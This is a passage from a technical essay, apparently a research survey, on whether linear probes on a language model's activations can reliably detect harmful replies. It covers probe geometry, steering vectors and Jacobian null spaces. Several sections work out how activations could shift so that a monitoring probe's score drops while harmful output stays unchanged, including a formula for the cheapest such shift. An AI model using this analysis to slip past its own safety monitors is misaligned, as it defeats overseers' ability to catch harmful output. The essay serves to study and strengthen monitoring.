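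*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) states the hypothesis in causal terms. It defines a concept by pairs of outputs that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender, and distinguishes three possible meanings of "linear". In the subspace sense, the differences between paired words all point the same way. In the measurement sense, a linear probe can predict the concept's value. In the intervention sense, adding a fixed vector to the activation changes the concept without changing independent ones.

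Their link from the first sense to the second takes only a line. Let *λ* be the final activation and *γ(y)* the unembedding vector of word *y*, so that the probability of *y* is proportional to exp(*λ·γ(y)*). Then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = \lambda\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big) = \alpha\,\lambda\cdot\bar\gamma,$$

where $\bar\gamma$ is the shared gender direction and *α* is a positive number that depends on the pair. Park and colleagues also prove that, if a matching direction exists in the space of activations, adding it raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "king" over the French "roi".

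This is hard to extend to harm. The framework assumes that the sampled word reveals the value of the concept, but no single word makes a reply harmful in the way that "queen" makes it about a woman. The formula also predicts the model's own odds for the next word, whereas a monitor has to predict an outside judgment of the whole reply. Lee and colleagues stress that the proofs apply only to the last layer, while monitors such as the Gemini probes read a layer near the middle. Yet experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in those middle layers, which the proofs don't cover, and most of the known nonlinear codes at the last layer. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

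### Exceptions, and the Othello case

The strong form of the hypothesis has several counterexamples, any one of which is enough to refute it. Lee and colleagues report in their survey that GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3 models place numbers on a spiral when adding. Recurrent networks, an older design that keeps one running state as it processes a text, can encode a token's position in concentric layers.

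A linear probe can still work for some exceptions to the linear representation hypothesis. Suppose the seven days of the week sit evenly around a circle. A straight line can separate any one day from the other six, or the weekend from the working week. It can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest, because the segment from Monday to Wednesday crosses the segment from Tuesday to Thursday, so the convex hulls of the two groups overlap. If harmful activations formed a ring around the harmless ones, no linear probe in that plane could separate them, because the harmless activations would be weighted averages of harmful ones.

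There is also some dispute about whether the curved shapes are real exceptions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) argues that linear superposition can produce rich shapes on its own by preserving structure already in the data. But it allows that a direction that encodes a coordinate, rather than the presence of something, may be a real exception. It also notes that researchers still don't agree on how to formulate the hypothesis.

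How often two names appear together in the training data also seems to affect whether a model represents the relation between them linearly. In work that Lee and colleagues review, GPT-J and OLMo 7B had linear representations of relations between names that often appear together, such as a country and its capital. Researchers found no linear representation for rarer pairings, such as a company and its chief executive. Dangerous knowledge is presumably closer to the rarer pairings, but this is a guess, because these results concern relations between two names and harmfulness is a property of a whole reply.

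The Othello case is more instructive than any of these because the apparent exception disappeared when researchers changed the labels the probes had to predict. They trained a small GPT on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes on its activations could tell black discs from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, which looks like evidence of a nonlinear code. When the researchers instead labelled each disc as "mine" or "yours", accuracy reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers.

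This has the same structure as the drug example. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. The disc is black exactly when *mt* = 1. If a network encodes *m* and *t* along separate directions, a linear probe can recover ownership perfectly but, in the idealised case, cannot predict colour better than chance.

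A model might encode the topic, the user's apparent purpose and the level of detail along separate directions without having a direction for harm as a written policy defines it. Whether something counts as harmful under the policy may depend on how these features combine. Companies write such policies to meet legal and practical needs, so there is no particular reason to expect a network to have a direction that matches one.

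### What a testable claim has to specify

Lee and colleagues propose replacing claims about features in general with testable claims that specify a model *M*, a location *l* inside it, a feature *f* with a rule $y_f$ for labelling texts, and a distribution *D* of texts. Each claim must also state whether it concerns formation or use.

Formation is about whether a linear map can recover the feature from the activations. It holds if there are weights *W* and a constant *b* such that

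$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\,\ell\big(W h_l(x)+b,\;y_f(x)\big)\big]\le\varepsilon,$$

where *h_l(x)* is the activation, *ℓ* penalises wrong predictions and *ε* is a tolerance fixed in advance. Use is about whether the model's later computation depends on the feature, which researchers test by intervening on the activation.

The tolerance must be chosen carefully when the feature is rare. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are harmful and *ℓ* counts errors. A probe that never flags anything has an error rate of 0.01%, so with a tolerance of 0.1%, every network would count as representing harm linearly. Balanced test data avoids this, as does a loss that penalises missed harm heavily.

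The choice of layer matters because a concept's direction changes between layers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compares a concept's main direction at the start and end of the layers where the concept takes shape, across 493 concept-model pairs. The cosine similarity between the two directions (1 if identical, 0 if perpendicular) averaged 0.285 and was below 0.5 in 91.5% of pairs. A direction that works at one layer may therefore work badly a few layers later.

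A monitoring team only needs the model to form a feature that tracks harmful content, because a probe can detect the feature whether or not the model uses it. The claim that harmful output *must* leave a signature also requires that generating the text depend on that feature. Without that dependence, the feature might form for every harmful text under one set of weights, but a different set could produce the same text without it.

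### An argument from architecture

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to derive linear features from the design of the transformer. If its Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem covered harm, it would provide the kind of signature that the simple-probe reading requires.

They assume that each layer adds to the residual stream, that the model applies the same weights at every position, and that the scores for the next token are a linear function of the final activation. (This leaves out the final normalisation, which isn't linear.) They also rely on a linear step inside attention. After an attention head has computed how much weight to give each position, it applies a fixed linear function, which researchers call the OV circuit, to the activations there and passes on the result.

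Let *W* be either of these linear maps, and let *h(c)* be the activation in context *c*. Saurez and colleagues call a feature *f* communicable if at least two contexts share a value of it, and if some vector *φ* and function *g* satisfy

$$\varphi^\top W h(c) = g(f(c)) \quad\text{for every context } c.$$

The theorem is that for any communicable feature *f*, the part of the activation relevant to *f* lies in the same subspace in every context.

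To prove it, set *w* = *W*ᵀ*φ*, so that the left-hand side becomes *w·h(c)*. If two contexts have the same value of *f*, then *w·h* is the same for both, and their activations can differ only at right angles to *w*. Now split each activation into a part along *w* and a remainder:

$$h(c) = \frac{w\cdot h(c)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w + \eta(c), \qquad w\cdot\eta(c)=0.$$

The remainder does not affect the readout, so everything relevant to *f* lies on the line through *w*. That line depends only on *φ* and the model's weights, so it is the same for every context.

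The proof is valid, but its conclusion adds almost nothing to its assumption. Calling a feature communicable already assumes that one fixed linear function of the activation gives the feature's value in every context. The theorem concludes that the feature has a fixed direction, which is the weight vector of that same function. For a yes-or-no feature such as harm, the assumption (with a *g* that distinguishes yes from no) requires *w·h* to equal one number on every harmful generation and a different number on every harmless one. A linear probe with its threshold between the two numbers would never make a mistake. Assuming that harm is communicable is therefore stronger than assuming the simple-probe reading, because an ordinary linear probe only needs its scores to fall on the correct side of the threshold.

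The definition also places no condition on *g*, so if *φ* is zero and *g* is the constant zero, any feature that has the same value in two contexts counts as communicable. The theorem is trivial unless *g* assigns different numbers to different values of the feature.

The idea that motivated the theorem is true. The parts of a transformer read the residual stream through linear maps, so whatever they read in this way must be linearly readable. But a model need not read a "harmful" feature to write harmful text. The unembedding matrix reads off one score per token, so each token has its own direction. A reply that explains how to make a poison is a long series of these readings, for words like "heat", "to", "80" and "degrees", and none of them requires computing whether the reply is harmful.

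If someone appends "Is this text harmful?" to the reply, the model's answer can be read linearly from the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no". But a model can write the reply without computing the activations that produce this answer. Safety training favors computing something close to harm, because the model has to refuse some requests. When a model generates harmful content, however, it has complied, so whatever normally triggers refusal was absent or too weak.

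Feed-forward blocks can also use information that no linear map can read. In the drug example, the label equals |*h*₁ + *h*₂| − 1. One neuron can compute *h*₁ + *h*₂ and replace negative results with zero, a second can do the same for −(*h*₁ + *h*₂), and their outputs add up to |*h*₁ + *h*₂|. Both neurons read their input linearly, so the theorem covers *h*₁ + *h*₂ but not the label, which is linearly readable only after the block computes it. Saurez and colleagues similarly acknowledge that features which act through nonlinear gating, such as the computation of attention weights, may not follow the theorem.

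Their own experiment shows how large the gap can be. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, which means finding the number *c* for which *b* × *c* leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by 97. They replaced the usual linear unembedding with a small nonlinear network, and trained a linear probe on the same hidden states without letting it affect the transformer's training. The nonlinear head reached about 95% accuracy on validation problems, and the linear probe about 20%. (Guessing would give about 1%.) In some runs with different random starting weights, the linear probe also succeeded, because the model arranged the numbers in a circle, a known solution for modular arithmetic.

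Saurez and colleagues take this as support for their theory, because it suggests that the linear unembedding forces ordinary transformers to use linear codes. That is reasonable for the last layer. But activations at a middle layer still pass through many feed-forward blocks, which process them nonlinearly, much like the head in the experiment. So for a monitor at a middle layer, the result suggests that the codes need not be linear. The model extracted the right answer from its activations 95% of the time, but a linear probe on the same activations missed most of those answers.

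They also report more favourable evidence. If a concept has one direction in every context, then the activation for the word "France" should help to classify a phrase such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Without training, and using the best attention head for each task, this method reached 84% accuracy on six kinds of animal in Llama 3 8B and 83% on five countries. On six emotions it reached only 52%, well above the 17% expected from guessing but below the 68% the model achieved when the experimenters compared its probabilities for the class names. Harm seems more like an emotion than a country in this respect, because it depends on a whole passage.

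### Probes and steering vectors are different kinds of object

If a model has a direction for harm, researchers have two common ways of finding it. They can fit a probe, which gives a weight vector for detecting harm, or compute a steering vector, which they add to activations to make the output more or less harmful. Both are lists of *d* numbers, and researchers often compare them or use one in place of the other. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that this confuses two kinds of object.

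The difference appears when the coordinates change. Replace every activation *h* by *Ah*, where *A* is an invertible matrix. A steering vector *v* is a difference between activations, so it becomes *Av*. A probe *w* has to keep giving the same scores, so it becomes $A^{-\top}w$, the inverse transpose of *A* times *w*:

$$(A^{-\top}w)\cdot(Ah) = w\cdot h.$$

If *v* = *w* = (1, 1) and *A* doubles the first coordinate, the steering vector becomes (2, 1) and the probe becomes (0.5, 1). The two were identical before the change and now point in different directions, although each still works exactly as before.

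Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, no rule for converting probes into steering vectors works consistently under all such changes, except the useless rule that converts everything to zero. A conversion requires an inner product, which is a way of measuring lengths and angles, and the linear representation hypothesis doesn't supply one. Park and colleagues proposed an inner product that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. Lee and colleagues note a later finding that even random concepts come out nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, which weakens the evidence for that inner product.

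Successful steering is weak evidence that a probe along the same direction will detect the behaviour. It shows that moving the model's activations in that direction can produce the behaviour, but the model may produce the same behaviour in other ways when it isn't being steered. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared steering vectors made with seven kinds of training prompt for Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 datasets of assistant behaviour and personality. For the same behaviour, different prompts gave vectors that pointed in distinct directions but worked about equally well, so a behaviour doesn't have a unique steering direction. Detection and steering are still related, since Braun also found that steering was more reliable when examples with and without the behaviour were better separated along the vector.

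### One function, many sets of activations

In a transformer, anyone with access to the weights can carry out some of these coordinate changes without affecting the output at all. *SliceGPT* (2024), which presents a method for compressing models, is built on this fact. Let *Q* be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing lengths, so that *Q*ᵀ*Q* is the identity. Write a feed-forward block as *F(h)* = $W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}h)$, where *σ* is its nonlinear function. Now replace $W_{\text{in}}$ by $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ by $QW_{\text{out}}$. On a rotated activation *Qh*, the new block computes

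$$F'(Qh) = Q\,W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Q h) = Q\,F(h).$$

Adding this to the residual stream gives *Qh* + *QF(h)* = *Q*(*h* + *F(h)*), which is the original result rotated by *Q*. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the rotation cancels before the nonlinear function and returns after it, so *σ* doesn't need to be linear. The rotation is also compatible with RMSNorm, because it doesn't change a vector's length and an engineer can move the learned scale factors into the next weight matrix. Attention blocks work the same way. If the token embeddings are rotated and the unembedding matrix undoes the rotation, the new model gives exactly the same next-token probabilities as the old one for every input. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries, so models that use it allow only rotations that leave the all-ones vector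 unchanged, unless someone first rewrites them in RMSNorm form.

The linear probe introduced at the start, with *w* = (1.5, 1, −2) and *b* = −0.5, gave the activation (2, −1, 0.5) a score of 0.5 and flagged it. If *Q* moves the first coordinate to the end, the activation becomes (−1, 0.5, 2), its score drops to −5.5, and the probe no longer flags it. If the engineers also apply *Q* to the probe, *w* becomes (1, −2, 1.5) and the score is 0.5 again. The original and rotated models write the same harmful replies to the same prompts, but a probe that is perfect on one may be useless on the other.

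Refitting doesn't always remove the dependence on coordinates. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) tested a method that judges from activations whether a retrieved passage contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The method chooses its directions separately for each passage. Across five models, changes of coordinates that preserved each model's function reversed a median of 26% of the decisions, while rerunning the method with new random seeds reversed none of 1,200. The reversals came from a statistical step that treats each coordinate separately and so depends on which coordinates the model uses. Scores that don't depend on the coordinates stayed the same and discriminated about as well.

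Separately trained models seem to differ in a similar way. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open model, trained from different random starts. A dictionary of feature directions learned from one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant guess would have. McCann then fitted a single rotation between the two copies on one batch of activations. With the rotation applied, the share of variance the dictionary explained came within 0.025 of the level for a dictionary trained on the second copy itself. The rotations looked statistically random. The features therefore pointed in different directions in each copy but kept largely the same arrangement relative to one another. These models are tiny, and McCann leaves models with more than 10 billion parameters to future work.

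Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) prove in *All or None* that, under suitable conditions, either all models with identical output probabilities have a given linear property at the last layer or none do. In the simplest case, two such models have the same number of dimensions, and in each model both the activations and the differences between unembedding vectors span all of them. An invertible linear map *A* then takes the first model's activations to the second's, so if *w* separates two classes in the first model, $A^{-\top}w$ separates them in the second. A model's output probabilities can therefore determine whether two classes are linearly separable at the last layer without determining which direction separates them.

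A model's next-token scores depend only on the part of the final activation that interacts with the unembedding vectors, so two models with identical outputs can differ in the rest. If a signature of harm lay in that remaining part, a model could lack it and still produce the same text as a model that had it.

Yao and colleagues conclude that anything that changes while the function stays the same is a property of the weights, not the function. They accept the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about that model. This is enough for a monitoring team, which fits its probe to the model it runs. Their argument rules out only a universal direction that harmful output must have, so the most one can claim is that for each set of weights there is some direction that works.

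### Which form would imply the simple-probe reading

The weak form of the hypothesis does not imply the simple-probe reading, since harm may not be among the features it covers. The strong form implies it only if the network uses harm, as the policy defines it, as one of its features, and a linear probe can read that feature without error on every text. Formation in Lee and colleagues' sense does imply the simple-probe reading if it holds for this one feature at the given model and layer, with the policy's verdict as the label, a loss that counts errors, a tolerance of zero, and a distribution that gives some probability to every text the model can generate. Zero average error over such a distribution means no error on any of those texts, so for linear probes this form of the hypothesis and the simple-probe reading are the same claim.

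## Many activations for one output

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different texts almost never produce the same activations in a language model. But the next step, from activations to output, maps many different activations to the same output. For example, "The capital of France is" and "France's capital city is called" give different vectors at the last position, and a competent model continues both with "Paris".

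The unbounded reading relies only on the first map, so the second doesn't undermine it. A linear probe is more limited because it can't look up the text.

"The same output" can mean the same probabilities for every next token, the same most likely token, or text that is equally useful to someone who wants to do harm. More activations count as producing the same output under looser definitions.

### Where the differences disappear

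Some differences between activations don't affect the output probabilities. Because the final RMSNorm discards scale, *h* and 2*h* give identical predictions (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). With LayerNorm, adding the same number to every entry has no effect either. Rescaling can therefore defeat a last-layer probe that reads unnormalised activations. The linear probe from the first section, with *w* = (1.5, 1, −2) and *b* = −0.5, gave the activation (2, −1, 0.5) a score of 0.5. Dividing the activation by four lowers the score to −0.25 without changing the output. Engineers can prevent this by normalising activations before probing them.

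Scale does matter at a middle layer. Each later block normalises its input, so it adds the same vector to the residual stream whether the activation is *h* or 2*h*. But that addition is half as large relative to 2*h* as it is to *h*, so the final vector points in a different direction.

Adding the same amount to every token's score doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so scores of 5, 3 and 1 give the same probabilities as 105, 103 and 101. Lee and Kondor use this to show that adding the same vector to all of a model's unembedding vectors doesn't change its predictions. It is less clear that this also lets different activations produce the same output. That would require a direction in activation space that raises all 100,000 or so scores equally, and there may be no such direction if the unembedding matrix has only a few thousand columns.

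If the software always picks the most likely token, the freedom becomes much larger. Write *γ(y)* for the unembedding vector of token *y*, with any learned scale factors included. With RMSNorm, *y* wins wherever

$$(\gamma(y)-\gamma(z))\cdot h > 0 \quad\text{for every other token } z.$$

These inequalities define a convex cone. If two activations both give "heat", so does every weighted average of them and every positive multiple of either. Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) note in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* that infinitely many internal states could have generated any given word. When the software samples tokens at random, an activation can produce "heat" without satisfying the inequalities, because softmax gives every token a nonzero probability.

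The same dangerous content can also be written in many ways. A recipe can be in English or Welsh, use Celsius or Fahrenheit, and list its steps or embed them in a story. The injectivity theorem implies that all these versions have different activations, yet a reader could do equal damage with any of them.

### The directions that the unembedding barely amplifies

The unembedding matrix turns a few thousand numbers into many more scores, so it could in principle pass on every difference between two vectors. A singular value decomposition shows how strongly it responds to each direction:

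$$W_U = \sum_i \sigma_i\, a_i v_i^\top.$$

The $v_i$ are perpendicular directions in activation space. Moving an activation a distance *ε* along $v_i$ changes the scores by $\varepsilon\sigma_i a_i$, where $a_i$ is a fixed pattern over the vocabulary and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is how strongly the scores respond. If $\sigma_i$ is zero, the direction is in the matrix's null space and the scores do not change.

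*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) identifies directions in GPT-2 Small's final activations that the unembedding matrix, which converts activations into token scores, maps almost to zero. The matrix has 768 singular values, and they fall almost to zero from about the 755th onward. The paper calls the space spanned by the corresponding directions an effective null space. Certain neurons in the last layer write almost entirely into this space. Their output lengthens the activation vector, so LayerNorm divides the vector by a larger number, and the token scores move closer together. This makes the model less confident but hardly changes the ranking of tokens.

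A direction can be in the matrix's null space and still affect the output. But if the null space is exact, some changes to the final activation have no effect on the output. The activation is the sum of a part *n* in the null space and a part *r* at right angles to it. Replacing *r* + *n* with *r* − *n* keeps both the length and the scores the same, so with RMSNorm the prediction is identical. The output of a probe with weight on *n* could still change a lot.

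Real models may have little room to vary their activations without changing the output. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. For each document, Xu replaced the part of the final activation that lay in the weakest 5% of directions with its average over other documents, then compared the effect with that of random changes of the same length. As expected, the replacement moved the scores less than random changes did, but it changed the prediction more, by several times on average. The most likely token changed in 25–48% of documents, depending on the model, compared with 10–29% for random changes. The harm to prediction was concentrated in a minority of documents, and the typical document showed little.

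This happens because most token scores barely affect the output. Suppose "cup" and "glass" are equally likely after "She poured the milk into the". Raising one score by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 changes the odds between them. The same changes to two absurd continuations' scores are just as large but have almost no effect on the output. A direction has a small singular value when tokens across the whole vocabulary differ little along it, but the few plausible ones may still differ considerably.

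Only the two Qwen3 models had singular values close to zero in the weakest band, with two or three each. In Xu's other models, the last step discards the vector's scale (and, in Pythia, its average) but has no clear null space beyond that. Treating small changes in the scores as no change in the output would therefore overestimate how much the vector can vary in those models without affecting the output.

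### When a probe's score can move on its own

Let *o(h)* be the output scores as a function of the activation *h* at the layer a probe reads. The Jacobian *J* is the matrix of rates at which each score responds to each entry of *h*. For a small change *δ*,

$$o(h+\delta) \approx o(h) + J\delta,$$

while the score of a linear probe changes by exactly *w·δ*. A change hides from the output if *Jδ* = 0, and it fools the probe if *w·δ* is sufficiently negative.

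Whether both can happen together depends on the row space of *J*, the set of all weighted sums of its rows. If *w* lies in the row space, then *w* = *J*ᵀ*a* for some vector *a*, and

$$w\cdot\delta = a\cdot(J\delta).$$

The probe's score can change while the output stays fixed to first order exactly when *w* lies outside the row space of *J*. If *w* lies in the row space, any *δ* with $J\delta=0$ leaves the score unchanged. Otherwise, *w* has a non-zero component $w_n$ orthogonal to every row, so $Jw_n=0$. Moving the activation by $-t\,w_n$ then lowers the score by $t\lVert w_n\rVert^2$ and has no first-order effect on the output.

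The same equation gives a price for moving the score when *w* is inside. Since $|a\cdot(J\delta)| \le \lVert a\rVert\,\lVert J\delta\rVert$, a score change of size *Δ* forces an output change of at least

$$\lVert J\delta\rVert \ge \frac{\Delta}{\lVert a\rVert}.$$

Suppose activations have three coordinates and the output depends only on the first two:

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad h=(2,1,3).$$

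Suppose a probe flags any activation that scores 2 or more. With weights (0.6, 0, 0.8), the probe gives *h* a score of 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.6. Setting the third coordinate to zero lowers the score to 1.2, so the probe no longer flags the activation, but the output is still (2, 1). With weights (1, 0, 0), the score is 2, and it can fall only if the first coordinate falls, which changes the output. In this second case *a* = (1, 0), so the output must change by at least as much as the score.

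The example uses exact null directions for simplicity, but directions with a weak effect on the output are more common. Suppose the output has a third score equal to 0.01 times the third coordinate, which puts every probe in the row space. For the weights (0.6, 0, 0.8), *a* is (0.6, 0, 80), whose length is about 80. The drop of 2.4 then requires an output change of only 0.03, so being in the row space gives this probe almost no protection.

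Real transformers almost never meet the exact condition. The final normalisation discards scale, so the Jacobian for the next token has at least one null direction at every layer, and a probe would meet the condition only if its weights were exactly perpendicular to that direction. How much the output must change to lower the probe's score matters more than whether it must change at all.

Even if evading a monitor requires a large change to the output, the changed output may still be harmful. If the top token's score exceeds the next highest by *m*, any change to the scores smaller than *m*/√2 leaves the same token on top, so the reader sees the same word. Larger changes might only replace "heat" with "warm", or metric units with imperial ones. A monitor is safe from evasion only if every activation that leads to any harmful output scores above its threshold, which is a much stronger requirement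 than a tight link between the probe and one particular output.

The output can also change while the probe's score stays the same. Lee and Kondor define a probe-invisible subspace, which contains all the directions a given set of probes can't detect. For a single linear probe on 4,096 dimensions, this subspace has 4,095 dimensions. The probe (1, 0, 0) gives the activation (1, 1, 3) a score of 1 and passes it. If the second coordinate rises from 1 to 5, the score stays at 1 and the activation still passes, although the output changes a great deal. If the second output is the dangerous one, this probe misses the danger even though the probe lies entirely in the row space.

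### How much later layers ignore

A change to the residual stream at a middle layer persists to the last step unless later blocks cancel it. It then affects the next token unless the last step discards or barely uses it. The architecture alone doesn't determine how often a change has little or no effect on the next token, so that has to be measured.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did so in *FishBack*, a paper on steering. They measured changes in the prediction by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For a small change *δ*,

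$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta,\qquad G=J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)J,$$

where *p* is the list of next-token probabilities. The middle factor gives weight to score differences among plausible tokens and almost none to the rest, which avoids the mistake of counting all tokens equally.

In GPT-2 Small, the strengths of the directions in *G* fall by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred. Wang and colleagues summarise this as an effective rank, a count of the directions that carry most of the effect. Its median ranged from 2% to 17% of the 768 dimensions across the layers they tested, or about 15 to 130 directions. In the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, it was below 0.2% of the 4,096 dimensions, or roughly eight directions. However, their method for these larger models kept only 50 directions, so it could not have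 found an effective rank above 50.

Their main theorem gives the cheapest way to steer a concept by a chosen amount. Put a probe's weights in place of the concept, and the same calculation gives the smallest disturbance to the prediction that lowers the probe's score by *Δ*:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\min}\approx\frac{\Delta^2}{2\,w^\top G^{+}w},$$

where $G^+$ is the pseudoinverse of *G*. This applies when *w* has no component in the null space of *G*; if it has one, the minimum is zero. A company could estimate this cost for its own probe, which would say more than a check on whether the probe satisfies the row-space condition.

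If only eight directions out of 4,096 mattered, most probes would have nearly all their weight on directions that don't affect the output. But *G* describes one token in one context. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), another paper on steering, points out that later tokens attend to a changed activation, so the change can affect them even if the next token doesn't depend on it. To cover a whole reply, *J* also needs rows for every later token. If each of 500 tokens depended on eight directions that affected no other token, the reply could depend on 4,000 of the 4,096 dimensions. Real tokens presumably share many directions, so the total could be far smaller, but Wang and colleagues' measurements don't settle how much smaller.

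The Jacobian also describes only small changes. To study larger ones, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved in 50 steps from one prompt's activations after the first layer to another's. At each step they ran the rest of the model and compared the final activations. With unrelated prompts, the output typically stayed nearly constant, changed sharply somewhere in the middle, then stayed nearly constant again. They call the flat stretches stable regions. Untrained models didn't have them, and the boundaries were sharper in larger models and after more training. The experiments used OLMo and Qwen2 models of up to 7 billion parameters. They saw similar results in several other families but not in Gemma.

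Within a stable region, activations can change by more than an infinitesimal amount while the output barely changes. Stable regions might still help probes, because prompts with similar meanings tended to share a region. If harmful replies came from a few regions that produced no harmless ones, a probe could learn to recognise those regions. But the experiments didn't test harmful content, and similarity of the next word is a poor guide to whether a whole reply is dangerous.

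### A study of interchangeable steering vectors

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) make the most direct claim that models ignore most of activation space, in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. They argue that a steering vector *v* can't be unique, because adding any vector from the null space of *J* gives another with the same effect. They illustrate this with the same three-coordinate *J* as the example above. The argument is correct for small changes if the null space contains nonzero vectors. They also claim that the null space covers 86–94% of all dimensions and that experiments confirm this.

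In one experiment, researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at a middle layer towards five traits: formality, politeness, positive sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Each steering vector was the average difference in activations across 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then added a random vector at right angles to the steering vector and used classifiers to score the model's replies to 100 new prompts. They measured the effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, counting values below 0.2 as negligible. Over ten random vectors per trait, *d* averaged 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen.

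They also compared steering vectors from two extraction methods. The cosine similarity between them ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the difference in trait scores never exceeded 0.26. For sentiment in Llama, two vectors that pointed in largely opposite directions had similar effects. One would also expect this result if neither vector changed the measured trait much.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the null space by computing the covariance of activations over 200 prompts and counting the directions with appreciable variance. This measures where activations vary, but the argument depends on the null space of *J*, which consists of directions in which a change in activations doesn't affect the output. In the three-coordinate example, if the 200 prompts differed only in the third coordinate, the covariance method would classify the first two coordinates as null, even though they are the only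 ones that affect the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check the two spaces against each other.

The number of prompts also nearly guarantees the result. With one activation per prompt, the activations from 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 directions. That leaves at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions and 90% of Qwen's 2,048 with no variance, whatever the model does with them. The paper's printed percentages also don't follow from its formula. Its effective ranks of 57 for Llama and 139 for Qwen would give null fractions of 98.6% and 93.2%, but it prints 94% and 86%, which result from dividing by 1,000 instead of by the number of dimensions.

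The perturbations may also have been too small. In the tests with trait classifiers, the random vectors had length 1, and the paper doesn't give the length of the steering vectors. If a steering vector had length 10, adding a perpendicular unit vector would turn it by less than 6 degrees. Finding little difference in behaviour would then provide almost no evidence about the null space.

A separate test used random vectors as long as the steering vector itself and measured the change in the next-token scores. A vector in the null space would leave those scores alone. These moved them by 54–105% as much as steering did:

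| Model | Trait | Change from steering | Further change from the perpendicular vector | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 94% |
| Qwen | Truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 105% |
| Llama | Formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 54% |
| Llama | Politeness | 116.9 | 98.7 | 84% |

Venkatesh and Kurapath draw the opposite conclusion from this test. They divide the effect of adding the perpendicular vector by the effect of replacing the steering vector *v* with a random one of equal length. The ratio was always below 1, which they read as a sign that perpendicular changes are unusually harmless. But adding a perpendicular vector moves the activation by ‖*v*‖, while replacing *v* with a random vector moves it by about √2‖*v*‖. If the model were equally sensitive in every direction, the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. For Qwen, the five ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's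 were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, but the replacement also removes the steering vector's own effect, which in Llama was larger than that of the perpendicular vector.

The study does support the more modest claim that classifiers of broad traits such as politeness often give similar scores to replies that come from noticeably different activations. Many activations can therefore fit one loose description of the text, and a policy on harmful content is also a loose description. This many-to-one relation doesn't require the model to ignore anything.

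### Activations that some text can reach

These experiments and the row-space condition all treat activation space as continuous, so *h* can move anywhere in it. Someone with access to the model's internals can set an activation to any value, but a user who can only type is limited to activations *A(x)* that some text *x* produces. The simple-probe and adversarial readings concern only these activations, so an activation that no text produces is not a counterexample to either reading.

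Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) work out this distinction in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. With a finite vocabulary, the possible texts form a countable set, so the activations they can produce are isolated points in a continuum. Using the same analytic-function argument as the injectivity proof, they prove that a steered activation has probability zero of matching one that a text produces. This holds for random steering vectors and for the usual kind, computed as a difference between two averages. Someone could choose a vector to make a steered activation match another text's at one position, but the two would almost surely differ again at the next.

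In three small models, the inversion algorithm SIPIT recovered prompts from ordinary activations but found no prompt that matched steered ones. The theorems do not account for rounding, but the experimental result also held in a model compressed to 4 bits.

This shows that success in steering a model is poor evidence about what prompts can do, but the result gives a probe much less protection than it might seem to. The theorems concern exact equality, so a point within a billionth of a reachable activation would still count as unreachable. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ texts of 100 tokens, and some of them might come very close to a given steered state. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu leave that question to future work. To get past a probe, a text also only has to produce harmful output from some activation that scores below the threshold, whether or not that activation resembles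 a steered one.

For a linear probe, what matters is whether real texts vary along the ignored part of its weights. If *C* is the covariance matrix of activations from real texts, and the output ignores the same directions in every context, this part contributes a variance of

$$w_n^\top C\,w_n$$

to the probe's score. In the three-coordinate example, if every real text gave a third coordinate of 3, the contribution would be zero. The drop from 3.6 to 1.2 would be possible in the space but would never occur. Here covariance is the right thing to measure. Venkatesh and Kurapath's low effective ranks suggest that real activations vary mainly along a modest number of directions, although 200 prompts are too few to establish that.

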